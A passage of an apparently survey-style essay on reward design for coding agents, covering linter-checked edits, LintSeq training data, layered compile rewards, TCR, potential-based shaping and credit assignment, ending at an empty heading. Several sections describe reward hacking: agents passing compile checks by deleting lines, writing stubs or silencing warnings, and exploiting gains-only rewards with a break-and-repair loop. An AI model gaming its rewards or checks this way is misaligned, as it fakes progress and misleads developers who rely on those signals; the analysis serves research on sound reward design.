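Agents lose correct code far more often if they have to keep editing. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, made a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revise 30 faulty functions three times each, whether or not the function already worked. When the model saw up-to-date test output, 82% of its functions were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two. Their explanation is a simple balance:

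change in the share correct = (share wrong × chance of repairing a wrong function) − (share correct × chance of breaking a correct one)

Once 82% of the functions are correct, only 18% can still improve. A revision four times as likely to repair a wrong function as to break a correct one would therefore still lower the share of correct functions. Most agents can stop when they think they have finished, so the experiment probably overstates the risk in normal use.

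Outdated feedback makes models break working code more often. Gao and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, 135 functions that were already correct and allowed it to leave them unchanged. It broke 4 when it saw current test output and 34 when it saw an error message from an earlier, faulty version. An agent that makes a series of edits without rerunning the tests may face the same problem, since the last error message it saw no longer describes the current code.

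In a further experiment with the smaller model, Gao and colleagues checked every revision, accepting it only if it passed a set of tests and otherwise keeping the last good version. The model no longer broke any of the functions that were correct at the start, but it repaired fewer of the faulty ones. Each task was a single function, so no edit could leave a change across several files half-finished, and the experiment does not show how the check would affect larger changes.

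### How many edits a reward can penalise

The number of edits limits how much temporary breakage a reward can penalise, because an attempt with n edits has only n − 1 versions between the original program and the final one that might be broken.

Cui and colleagues' agents receive a reward that depends on individual edits. They changed the project's files only about four times per attempt when fixing reported problems (38,330 changes in 9,600 attempts), but about 27 times per attempt when building a whole project (74,673 changes in 2,814 attempts).

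Four changes per attempt doesn't necessarily conflict with the single-edit patches that Gupta and colleagues found in most runs, because the models differ and the definition of a change may differ too. Agents often create temporary files, such as a script that reproduces a bug. Gupta and colleagues remove most of these before measuring distance, but a count of every change to the project's files could include them, even though they rarely break anything.

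Longer attempts have more chances to break the code. Suppose each intermediate version has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of the others. An attempt with four edits has three intermediate versions and a 27% chance that at least one is broken. With 27 edits, there are 26 intermediate versions and the chance is 94%. The average number of broken versions rises from 0.3 to 2.6.

Real breakage tends to last for several edits in a row, because a changed function stays incompatible with its callers until the agent has updated them all. This concentrates the broken versions in fewer attempts without changing the averages of 0.3 and 2.6. An attempt with one far-reaching change could then receive many penalties in a row, while most other attempts receive none.

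The type of checker also matters when an agent builds a project from nothing. Most tests have never passed at that stage, so an unfinished program can fail them without breaking working code. But a compiler rejects a file that refers to a function the agent has not written yet. A reward based on compilation could therefore penalise many of the 27 steps, while one based on tests that stop passing would penalise little until the project had working parts.

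## Requiring every edit to leave well-formed code

The first criterion for a good edit is that the program stays well-formed. Developers can enforce this by making the editing tool reject edits that break the code, by leaving such edits out of the training data, or by penalizing them in the reward. Rejection is the strictest method, because the agent can then never pass through a broken state.

### Editing tools that refuse broken code

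*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) builds the requirement into the command its agent uses to edit files. The agent gives a first line, a last line and the replacement text, and a linter checks the result. If the linter finds a serious error, such as wrong indentation or an extra bracket, the tool discards the edit, shows the agent the error and prompts it to try again.

On 300 SWE-bench tasks, an agent using GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% with this command, 15.0% with the command without its linter, and 10.3% with only general-purpose shell commands. The agent solved nine more tasks with the linter than without it, a difference small enough that chance could explain part of it. Yang and colleagues attribute the gain to a common failure in which the agent introduced a syntax error and then edited the same lines repeatedly.

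The linter rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of the agent's runs on the full set of 2,294 tasks. The agent's chance of eventually getting an edit accepted fell from 90.5% before its first attempt to 57.2% after one rejection. The rejection itself may not have caused the drop, because difficult edits are more likely to fail the first time. Current models solve about four-fifths of similar tasks and probably make fewer edits that the linter would reject.

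This check was also too lenient to block most deliberate breakage. In Python, checking for syntax errors would let through every edit in the four-caller example.

A stricter check can block correct changes. Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction*, trained a small neural network to repair students' C programs one symbol at a time. Their system rejected any edit that introduced more compiler errors. The network could change a semicolon to a comma by deleting the semicolon and inserting a comma, but the deletion alone might add an error, and the system would reject it. They therefore added four replacement edits that each make both changes at once. This worked because they could list the common pairs in advance, which nobody can do for changes to programs in general.

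Many later agents report errors and let the edit stand. Anthropic's documentation for its text editor tool describes replacing the text and returning the result, with no check in between. Claude Code can also connect to a language server, a program that keeps track of names and types across a project. According to CircleCI (2026), the server takes milliseconds to report the type errors and missing imports that an edit introduced, so the agent can fix them in the same turn. According to a note in another agent's source code, hosted on Docs.rs, the developers removed checks for mismatched brackets because automatic compilation handles them better.

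When an agent breaks code deliberately, reporting the errors works much better than refusing the edit, because the agent can use the errors as a list of the calls it still has to update.

### Training data in which nothing breaks

A model can also learn to avoid broken states from examples that contain none. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, produced such examples with an algorithm called LintSeq. It starts from a finished program and takes it apart:

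1. Delete a line at random.
2. Run a linter on what remains.
3. If the deletion caused new errors, delete the lines that have them, and repeat until there are no new errors.
4. Save this version and return to step 1, until no lines are left.
5. Put the saved versions in reverse order and work out the edit that leads from each to the next.

In a four-line program, the first line sets an exchange rate, the next two define a function that multiplies a price by that rate, and the last prints a converted price. If LintSeq deletes the last line first, there are no new errors, because nothing else depends on it. If it then deletes the second line of the function, the function's first line has no body and must go too, which leaves only the exchange rate. Reversing these deletions builds the program in three edits, which add the rate, then the function, then the line that prints the price. But if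 LintSeq happens to delete the rate first, the function no longer works and must be deleted, and so must the line that uses it, so the whole program becomes a single edit.

No version in the sequence has errors that the finished program lacks, and every edit only adds lines. Breakage is never necessary because the linter makes each edit large enough to include all the lines that must be added together.

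The same design leaves out the changes that cause temporary breakage. If LintSeq took apart the finished currency program, the price function would have its currency parameter from the moment it appeared, and the old function would not be in the data. A model trained on such sequences gets no examples of edits that replace a line or repair an outdated call.

Piterbarg and colleagues turned about 88,900 Python programs into edit sequences and compared models trained on those sequences with models trained on the whole programs. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, a very small model (150 million parameters) had a success rate of 12.8% when trained on edit sequences and 9.1% when trained on whole programs, although the margins of error overlap. For models with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters, the average gain from training on edit sequences was 2.3 percentage points on HumanEval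 and 4.3 on MBPP, a similar set.

To find out whether the linter mattered, they also produced sequences by deleting lines at random, with about the same number of edits per program. Models trained on these sequences did worse. In this comparison, the smaller model scored 4.5% on HumanEval with random deletions and 6.4% with the linter, and a 400-million-parameter model scored 6.0% and 8.4%. However, random deletion both creates broken versions and separates lines that belong together, so the experiment can't show which lowered the scores.

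On HumanEval, models trained with LintSeq wrote more programs that passed the tests than models trained on whole programs, but their finished programs also had linter errors more often. This suggests that the benefit of LintSeq was not tidier code.

All these experiments involved writing new Python programs. Piterbarg and colleagues note that a model trained only on LintSeq data can't handle tasks that require deletions, and they suggest mixing in edits by human programmers. Their results support well-formed steps for new code but provide no evidence about changing old code, where avoiding breakage can require extra edits.

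### Rewards with a rung for compiling

Rewards can treat well-formed code as one rung on a ladder. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained a model to write fast programs with this reward:

| Finished program | Reward |
|---|---|
| No code in the answer | −0.05 |
| Does not compile | 0 |
| Compiles but crashes | 0.05 |
| Runs but gives wrong output | 0.10 |
| Correct | at least 0.15, and more if it is fast |

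The lower rungs are for hard tasks on which every attempt fails. Unlike a pass/fail reward, the ladder still gives higher rewards to the attempts that got furthest.

The evidence that the reward levels for failed programs help is mixed. The model solved 54.6% of the test tasks with the full reward and 39.5% when Jing and colleagues removed those levels. But it solved 50.0% with a plain pass/fail reward, which also lacks them. Removing either of two small bonuses for speed also reduced the result to about 40%. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons can't show that each part is necessary.

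*Generating refactored code accurately using reinforcement learning* (Palit and Sharma, 2024) used a similar reward to train models on a common refactoring, moving part of a Java function into a new function. The reward gave points if the result was grammatical, if it compiled, and if a separate tool recognised the refactoring. After this training, the best model passed 66 of 122 unit tests (54%), up from 41. About 80% of its outputs compiled, so compiling did not guarantee that the program still behaved correctly.

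Both rewards apply only to the finished program. Giving code that does not compile the lowest score makes sense there, because nobody can use it. If a developer scored the program after every edit, the same ladder would give odd results. The table below applies Jing and colleagues' ladder to the currency example, assuming that the tests require all four callers to show the right currency and that a correct program earns the minimum of 0.15.

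| Edits made | Direct route | Default-value route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6 | – | 0.15 |

After four edits on the direct route, only one outdated call remains, but the program scores the same as it did after the first edit and lower than before the agent started. The ladder scores programs by how far they get when someone tries to run them, which is a poor measure of how much work is left.

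If the agent received these scores after every edit, it would get a total of 0.15 for the direct route and 0.70 for the default-value route. It would get 1.00 for adding ten comments to the original program, one at a time, even though this does nothing useful.

Gupta, Kanade and Shevade rewarded individual edits. Their network received a small reward for an edit that removed at least one compiler error and the largest reward when the program compiled. It also received a small penalty for each action and a larger one for each edit, which discouraged pointless changes. This reward suited the task because the programs did not compile at the start and the only goal was to make them compile. A refactoring usually starts from a program that already works, so its first edit can only leave it working or break it.

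### Code that compiles but is still wrong

An agent can often make code compile without solving the problem, for example by deleting the line with the error, replacing a function with a stub (a version that does nothing useful), or switching off the warning. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, where an agent had to repair C and C++ programs that had failed to build. Training included no tests, so compilation was the only automatic check.

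When Li, Su and colleagues rewarded compilation alone, the share of programs that compiled rose sharply early on and then fell back. The share of correct repairs stagnated or declined slightly. They conclude that the reward pushed the model towards shortcuts, though they do not count how often it used each kind.

The remedy was a layered reward. A patch earns 0 if the program does not compile, 0.5 if it compiles but the repair is wrong, and 1 if it compiles and the repair is right. Another language model judges whether the repair is right by comparing what the patch does with what a developer's fix does. On 400 evaluation tasks, 38.5% of the agent's patches were correct before training with this reward and 48.0% were correct after.

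The important addition was the check on what the repair does. The half mark for compiling alone made little difference to correctness. When Li, Su and colleagues also continued training from the same midpoint without it, 47.5% of 400 patches were correct, two fewer than with it.

The half mark can even encourage shortcuts. Suppose that of eight attempts at a task, one is a shortcut and seven do not compile. The shortcut earns 0.5 and the group's average is about 0.06, so training makes the shortcut more likely. Li, Su and colleagues also divide each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards. This cancels out the size of the reward, so the shortcut gets the same boost that a correct repair would have had in its place.

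A shortcut earns a below-average reward only if the group's average is above 0.5, which requires some correct repairs. Averages above 0.5 were typical by the end of training with the layered reward. About 48% of evaluation patches were correct and another 38% compiled but were incorrect, for an average reward of 0.67.

The judge also accepts some shortcuts. Human reviewers checked 400 patches that compiled, half of which the judge had accepted, and agreed with its verdict on 90%. They rejected 24 of the 200 accepted patches. Eleven of these silenced the error message without fixing its cause, and six were cruder workarounds, such as disabling a warning.

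Li, Su and colleagues then added scores for individual steps in a way that does not require every step to compile. If the final program compiles, the judge reads the whole trajectory and gives each tool call a score between 0 and 1, according to whether it moved in the right direction and produced useful information. In an attempt with a positive advantage, training multiplies the update for each step by a weight:

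weight of a step = its score ÷ the average score in that attempt

If the average score is 0.6, a step that scores 0.9 has a weight of 1.5 and one that scores 0.3 has a weight of 0.5. For attempts with a negative advantage, lower-scoring steps get larger weights, so the worst steps receive the largest correction. The scores don't affect which attempts count as good.

With step scores, the share of correct repairs rose from 48.0% to 53.0%, and the average attempt fell from 23.5 steps to 17.0. Because the judge's input includes how the attempt ended, it can give a high score to an edit that broke the code on the way to a good repair. The experiment does not show how often this happened, and the typical repair changed only three lines in one file, which gives little opportunity for deliberate breakage.

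### Human programmers under the same rule

Some programmers have imposed a similar rule on themselves. Kent Beck, known for promoting test-driven development, calls it "test && commit || revert", or TCR. One command runs the tests, then commits the code if they pass or deletes everything the programmer has written since the last commit if they fail.

Beck tells the story in Increment's *Testing the boundaries of collaboration* (2019). He already committed his code whenever the tests passed. At a coding camp in 2018, a fellow programmer, Oddmund Strømme, proposed also deleting the code whenever they failed. Beck hated the idea but tried it because it was easy to test. He and his colleagues at first retyped the code they had lost, then began to split each change into smaller ones. Beck concluded that the rule "creates intense incentives for making changes in small steps".

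Other users report similar effects. *Test && Commit || Revert* (2024) praises the method for breaking complex problems into small ones and preventing long periods with broken code. Thoughtworks' *TCR (Test && Commit || Revert)* (2025) suggests evaluating the method for work with generative AI.

Users also found ways to satisfy the rule without making progress. In a post titled *test && commit || revert*, one programmer described becoming more cautious and writing "tests that test nothing" to avoid losing code. Notes from a group practice session, also titled *test && commit || revert*, recommend writing a test that expects the program to fail. Such a test passes while the feature is missing, so the programmer can commit it. The writer of the notes still missed seeing tests fail in the usual way. These are informal accounts by enthusiasts, many of whom treated TCR as an exercise, and none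 measured whether it led to better programs.

TCR is also more flexible than a check after every edit, because the programmer decides when to run the command. In the currency example, a programmer could change the function and all four callers before running the tests, but one mistake could then delete all five edits.

### Making unfinished code well-formed

In another approach, from programming language research, the Hazelnut editor puts typed holes where code is missing, so that unfinished code is still well-formed. Hazel, a programming environment based on the same theory, can also run programs with holes, computing whatever does not depend on the missing parts.

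Suppose the price function and its four callers were written in a language with typed holes. When the programmer makes the currency a required argument, each call gets a hole where the currency belongs. Each of the next four edits fills one hole. These are the same five edits as on the direct route, but the type checker accepts every version. A reward for well-formed code would not penalise any of the edits, and the programmer would not need a default value.

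Holes would also make the test score drop less, because tests of unrelated code could still run. But tests of the four callers would fail until the programmer filled in the currency, so a reward based on tests would still fall after the first edit.

If the reward accepts any well-formed program, an agent could also get the full reward by replacing every difficult part of the code with a hole. But holes are easier to detect than stubs because the editor tracks where they all are, so a developer could require that none remain at the end.

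Most coding agents work in languages without an editor like this. Some of these languages have placeholders. In Rust, for example, a programmer can write `todo!()` where a value belongs, and the program compiles but stops if it reaches that point. However, the agent itself would have to add the placeholder to each of the four calls. That takes as many edits as adding the currency, and the program would still not compile until the last one.

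## Paying for test progress at each edit

The second criterion for a good edit is that it must not lower the test score. A developer can turn this into a reward by running the tests after every edit and rewarding the agent according to how much the score changed. Small differences in the reward formula determine whether an agent gains or loses reward by temporarily breaking a program to improve it.

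### Two paths and four rules

Suppose a program has a test score of 0.90 and an agent has three edits to improve it. On the deep path, the agent reorganises the code. The score drops to 0.60 after the first edit, rises to 0.70 after the second, and reaches 1.00 after the third, which completes the task. On the shallow path, the agent's first edit patches one symptom and raises the score to 0.95, and the next two edits don't change it.

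A developer could pay for progress in at least four ways:

- Plain change pays the new score minus the previous one.
- Losses counted double works the same way, except that a fall costs twice its size.
- Change from the best so far pays the new score minus the highest earlier score.
- Gains only pays for a rise and charges nothing for a fall.

| Rule | Deep path, edit by edit | Deep total | Shallow path, edit by edit | Shallow total |
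|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain change | −0.30, +0.10, +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.05, 0, 0 | +0.05 |
| Losses counted double | −0.60, +0.10, +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.05, 0, 0 | +0.05 |
| Change from the best so far | −0.30, −0.20, +0.10 | −0.40 | +0.05, 0, 0 | +0.05 |
| Gains only | 0, +0.10, +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.05, 0, 0 | +0.05 |

When the reward for each edit is the plain change in score, the scores in the middle cancel out. The total is always the final score minus the first one, so the dip to 0.60 doesn't affect it. When losses count double, the agent loses twice the size of the dip and regains only half of that when the score recovers, so the deep path gets a lower total reward than the shallow one.

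Measuring from the best score so far is harsher still, because the agent is penalized after every edit that leaves the score below that best. The total penalty therefore depends on how long the program stays broken as well as how far the score falls. In the currency example, suppose the score starts at 0.90 and drops to zero while the program does not compile. If losses count double, the direct route totals −0.80 regardless of the number of callers. If each score is instead compared with the best so far, the direct route totals −3.50 with four callers and about −90 with a hundred. The default-value route earns +0.10 under every rule.

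### The break-and-repair loop

An agent can exploit the gains-only rule, even though it looks like the most favorable rule for deep changes. If the agent breaks the program so that the score falls from 0.90 to 0.60 and then restores it, it receives no penalty for the fall and a reward of 0.30 for the recovery. The program is then back in its original state, and the agent can repeat the cycle. Deleting a single bracket may stop every test from running, and restoring it would then give a reward of 0.90. Two rounds would give 1.80, which is more than most outcome rewards give for solving the task.

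This problem appeared in a 1998 experiment that Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the same mistake under controlled conditions. Their agents had to cross a small grid with a wall or a line of lava in the way. In 20 runs, the agents received a bonus for each step closer to the goal and no penalty for steps away from it. The agents did not learn the task in any of these runs, and nearly all their attempts ended in loops. When steps away were penalized, agents trained on the same measure of distance reached the goal in 97% of final attempts on the grid with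 a wall and 61% on the grid with lava. These agents were tiny and had no memory, so a language model might behave differently, but it would receive just as much reward for looping.

This is why designers penalise drops. Rewarding plain change already makes the loop worthless, since the agent loses 0.30 and then regains it. The two harsher rules add a margin of safety by making the loop lose 0.30 overall, but their extra penalty also falls on deep changes.

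Another way to remove the incentive to loop is to reward an edit only when it sets a new record. The deep path then earns +0.10, the shallow path +0.05 and the loop nothing. Cui and colleagues reward agents this way for finding relevant files, so that opening the same file twice earns no more than opening it once. If a developer used this method for tests, the per-edit reward would not penalize an agent for damaging the program after setting a record, and only the outcome reward would discourage that.

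### What published rewards charge

For tests, Cui and colleagues do charge for falls. When an agent repairs a reported problem, they pay the plain change in this score, multiplied by 0.2:

score = share of fail-to-pass tests fixed − 0.1 if any pass-to-pass test fails − 0.5 × share of pass-to-pass tests that fail

The score is 0 at the start and 1 once the task is complete, so any route to a correct program earns a total of 0.20, including both in the currency example. Cui and colleagues argue that this scheme discourages deliberately breaking and then repairing the program, because the penalty comes before the reward for recovery.

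Their reward for building a whole project treats gains and losses less equally. It counts the tests that start or stop passing, but caps each edit's gain at 3 points and its loss at 6, with each point worth 0.1. If one edit stops the program from compiling and a later edit restores all its tests at once, the agent loses 6 points and regains 3, a net loss of 0.3.

The cap also makes it possible again to gain reward by breaking tests and then repairing them. If one edit breaks 12 tests and the next four repair three each, the agent is penalized for six tests and rewarded for 12, a net gain of 0.6. Cui and colleagues intended the wider limit on losses to penalize breakage more strongly, but under that limit an agent loses no more for breaking 12 tests than for breaking six.

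Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COBALT*, measure from the best score so far. Their models solve programming-contest problems over several turns and write a complete new program in each one. The reward for a turn has three parts:

- 1 if the program passes every test, 0.2 if it passes at least half, 0 if it passes fewer, and −0.1 if it passes none
- 0.1 × (the new score − the best earlier score)
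- a bonus of up to 0.1 for the length and wording of the model's reasoning, or −0.9 if the answer breaks the required format

Without the third part, the first step of the deep path earns 0.17 and the first step of the shallow path earns 0.205, a small gap next to the reward of 1 for a correct program. However, Chen and colleagues train the model on each turn separately, so the turn that lowers the score to 0.60 gets no credit for a success two turns later.

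They justify this by arguing that a bad turn does little lasting harm, because the model can write a correct program on the next turn whatever came before. That is reasonable when each turn replaces the whole program, but it fails for smaller edits. In the currency example, after the first edit on the direct route, editing any one caller is not enough to complete the change.

Chen and colleagues first tried using the test score as the reward, and found that models learned to keep producing partly correct programs. The two paths suggest why such a reward would encourage this in general. If an agent received the full score after every edit, the shallow path would total 2.85 and the deep path 2.30.

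On LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, their method raised one model's success rate from 32.3% to 38.5% and another's from 22.7% to 31.7%. They did not compare the reward with and without the best-so-far term, so these gains provide little evidence about whether that term helps.

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, trained a model to write a program, review it and write a revised version, with as many revisions as it chose. The model could not run its code, but during training the developers tested every version. Each revision received a mark:

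| Change in test score | Mark |
|---|---|
| Rise | between 0 and +1, depending on size |
| Fall | between 0 and −1, depending on size |
| No change, some tests still fail | −1 |
| No change, all tests pass | +0.05 |

The marks for rises and falls follow a hyperbolic tangent, so they level off quickly as the change grows. A change of 0.05 counts as 0.46, 0.10 as 0.76, and 0.30 as almost 1. Jiang and colleagues then average the marks, giving each revision about 22% more weight than the one before.

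This average favours the deep path despite the penalty for falls, giving it +0.38 and the shallow path −0.61. The penalty for leaving an imperfect score unchanged is larger than the penalty for any fall, and the shallow path incurs it twice. But a model can avoid that penalty by stopping after its first small improvement, which gives an average of +0.46. The mark for progress therefore favours a quick patch over the deep path, so the incentive to prefer the complete solution has to come from the rest of the reward, which is given for passing every test.

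When Jiang and colleagues removed the per-edit rewards, the model's success rate fell from 52.21% to 39.19% on LiveCodeBench and by between 0.3 and 3.2 percentage points on three other benchmarks. They removed the rewards for improved, worsened and unchanged test results together, so the comparison does not show that penalising worse results helped. When asked to review its work, the trained model also made only one revision on 1,303 of 1,304 problems, so temporary breakage, which takes at least two revisions, could not occur on those problems.

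### Rewards that leave the best strategy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe to add to a task. They start from a potential, a number attached to every state, such as a program's test score. The extra reward for a step, known as potential-based shaping, is:

shaping reward = γ × potential after the step − potential before the step

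Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, there is no discount and the formula gives the plain change. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with the shaping reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

The proof only requires adding up the rewards. Call the potentials of successive states Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃. For an attempt with three steps, the discounted total is:

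(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens for any number of steps n, which leaves γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀. If the last potential is zero, only −Φ₀ remains, where Φ₀ is the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The shaping reward therefore lowers the average return of every policy by the same amount, so it does not change which policy is best.

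The guarantee requires that the potential depend on the current state and not on how the agent reached it. The shaping formula must also use the same discount as the training, and if there is no discount, every attempt must eventually end. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states the classical result for a potential that stays fixed throughout training, but Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that some changing potentials are safe too.

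Developers can easily overlook that the potential must be zero at the end. According to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, but no step follows the last one, so its potential stays in the total. Grześ gives an example with two possible endings. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no task reward and a potential of 1,000. Without a discount, the agent gets 110 for the right ending and 1,000 for the wrong one.

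For a coding agent, correct shaping uses plain change but also subtracts the final test score when the agent submits its program. The rewards are then −0.30, +0.10, +0.30 and −1.00 on the deep path, and +0.05, 0, 0 and −0.95 on the shallow path. Both total −0.90, so only the outcome reward favors one path over the other. Plain change omits the final subtraction, so over a whole attempt it amounts to partial credit for the final program. Cui and colleagues cite Ng, Harada and Russell as their inspiration, but their reward also omits the subtraction.

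Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task. With no discount, a reward of this form must add up to zero over any series of edits that returns the program to an earlier state. This gives a quick check, which plain change passes and the other three rules in the first table fail.

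### When a risky change is worth starting

So far, the agent has always finished the deep path. In practice, it may get stuck. Suppose it finishes with probability p and otherwise ends at 0.70, after scores of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70. Suppose also that an outcome reward pays 1 if the final program passes every test. Under plain change, the deep path earns 1.10 if it succeeds and −0.20 if it fails, while the shallow path earns 0.05. The deep path is better on average if:

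1.10p − 0.20(1 − p) > 0.05, which gives p > 0.25 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.19

The same calculation gives a threshold for each rule:

| Reward, including the outcome reward | Deep path succeeds | Deep path fails | Shallow path | Deep path is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | p > 0 |
| Correct shaping | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 | p > 0 |
| Plain change | 1.10 | −0.20 | 0.05 | p > 0.19 |
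| Losses counted double | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.05 | p > 0.42 |
| Change from the best so far | 0.60 | −0.70 | 0.05 | p > 0.58 |
| Gains only | 1.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 | always |

With an outcome reward alone, an agent with a 5% chance of finishing the deep path should still try it, because the shallow path never gets any reward. Under the plain-change rule, the agent should try it only if its chance is at least about 20%, and under the best-so-far rule, only if its chance is above 50%. The gains-only rule has the opposite fault, since it favours the deep path even when the agent is certain to fail.

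Some caution is arguably right, because a user would rather receive a program that passes 95% of its tests than one that passes 70%, and an outcome reward alone treats the two as equally bad. But this argument concerns the program that the agent submits, so it supports plain change more than the harsher rules. If an agent that gets stuck uses its third edit to restore the original files, the threshold under plain change falls from 0.19 to about 0.05. Under the best-so-far rule, the threshold falls only from 0.58 to 0.50, because that rule still penalizes the agent for the time the program spent broken, even though the user never sees the broken version.

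Published rewards usually give the per-edit part less weight than this example does. If it counts for a tenth as much, the threshold is about 0.02 under plain change and 0.07 under the best-so-far rule. Cui and colleagues' formula for repairs gives a threshold of about 0.11, assuming 100 tests and before any credit goes to earlier steps. Under Jiang and colleagues' full reward, the threshold is about 0.07 if the alternative is to keep making shallow revisions, but 0.31 if the alternative is to stop after the first one.

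A small weight gives less protection if training divides each advantage by the spread of the group's rewards, as Jiang and colleagues do. When only the per-edit rewards differ, this division cancels the weight. Suppose that of eight attempts at a task, four take the deep path, four take the shallow one, and none succeeds. Each deep attempt then gets an advantage of −1 and each shallow one +1. Averaged over many groups split this way, training favours the deep path only if p is above about 0.25, even with a tiny weight on plain change.

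Correct shaping avoids this problem, but as *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out, it gives all attempts that miss the goal the same return. The model then learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, as with a plain outcome reward. The paper's own method drops the zero potential at the end to learn faster. A developer who compares whole attempts therefore has to choose between learning from failed ones and leaving the best strategy unchanged.

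Shaping can still help when training keeps an estimate of how good each state is. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several such methods, adding a shaping reward has the same effect as starting from estimates based on the potential. Shaping therefore speeds up early learning if the potential is good, but misleads the learner for a while if it is poor.

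In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, a correct shaping reward based on straight-line distance raised the share of early attempts that ended in lava from 22.5% to 53.3%. The theorem guarantees that falling into lava is never the best strategy, but stepping into it earned an immediate bonus because the potential jumped from a negative value to zero. Conversely, a penalty on submission could teach a coding agent to put off submitting its work.

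The bias against deep changes is therefore strongest when p is low, as it is early in training and on hard changes. At first, a model may finish only one large refactoring in twenty. If the reward favors attempting them only when the model finishes at least one in five, training makes it less likely to try. It then gets less practice, so p may stay below the threshold even if the model could have learned to finish most of them.

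## Which edit is charged for the breakage

Plain change gives the same total whether or not a program breaks along the way. But training makes each edit more or less likely according to that edit's own advantage, so the way a developer divides the total among the edits also matters. On the deep path, where the test score goes from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.70 and 1.00, the three changes add up to +0.10. If each edit's reward is only its own change, the first edit gets −0.30 and training discourages it, even though the later success depended on it.

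### Local and forward-looking credit

The alternative is to credit an edit with its own change and all the changes that follow. The first edit on the deep path then gets −0.30 + 0.10 + 0.30 = +0.10. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave a formula that covers both rules and everything in between. With no discount, and with changes in test score as the only reward, it becomes:

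credit for an edit = its own change + λ × the next change + λ² × the one after that + …

The number λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the credit looks.

| λ | Deep path, edit by edit | Shallow path, edit by edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30, +0.10, +0.30 | +0.05, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.175, +0.25, +0.30 | +0.05, 0, 0 |
| 0.9 | +0.03, +0.37, +0.30 | +0.05, 0, 0 |
| 1 | +0.10, +0.40, +0.30 | +0.05, 0, 0 |

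The breaking edit gets positive credit only if λ is above about 0.85, and it gets more credit than the first edit on the shallow path only if λ is above about 0.93.

With λ = 1, the second edit on the deep path gets extra credit because it starts from a broken program, but this does not affect which edit training favours at that point. Any other edit the agent might have made there would have started from the same score of 0.60, so the low starting score raises the credit of all the alternatives equally.

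Forward-looking credit is noisy because it depends on everything the agent does afterwards, including unrelated mistakes, so the model needs more attempts to learn whether an edit was good. Local credit is much less noisy, but Schulman and colleagues show that it is biased unless the potential equals the average reward the agent will go on to earn from that state. They consider bias the worse problem because more data averages out noise, while biased credit can lead to a poor solution no matter how much data there is.

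A test score is a poor estimate of future reward in the middle of a refactoring. In the currency example, the score drops to zero after the first edit on the direct route, even though an agent that usually finishes such changes still has a good chance of success.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, ran into the problem with local credit when they trained a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The model writes a kernel, sees how it performed and writes a better one, over several turns. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard version, and an incorrect one scores 0. When each turn earned only its own score, poor early kernels that led to fast ones later got no reward for it. Giving every turn the best score in the attempt ignored what each turn had contributed. The final rule was:

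credit for a turn = its score + 0.4 × the next score + 0.16 × the one after that + …

Suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct but runs at half the standard speed, and the third runs at 1.5 times that speed. The scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8, so the first turn gets 0.61 instead of 0. The rule still favours getting a correct kernel early, since an attempt that produced the slow, correct kernel three times would give its first turn 1.25. Baronio and colleagues also tried a factor of 0.8, and the largest discounted score instead of the sum, but the sum with a factor of 0.4 worked best over eight turns.

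*MURPHY* (Ekbote, Lingam and colleagues, 2025) passes credit back without a discount. The model writes several programs for a task, then uses the error messages from each failed program to write several revisions of it. A failed program gets the higher of its own score and the best credit among its revisions. If a program passes 40% of the tests and one of its revisions passes all of them, the original program gets the full credit of 1.

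They also tried averaging a program's own score with the mean score of its revisions. If the program that passes 40% has two revisions, which pass 40% and 100%, it gets 0.55, less than a program that passes 60% and whose revisions do no better. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 52.2% of the HumanEval exercises after three tries when trained with the maximum and 41.9% when trained with the average. For a smaller model, the difference was only one percentage point.

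### How SWE-MILE divides the credit

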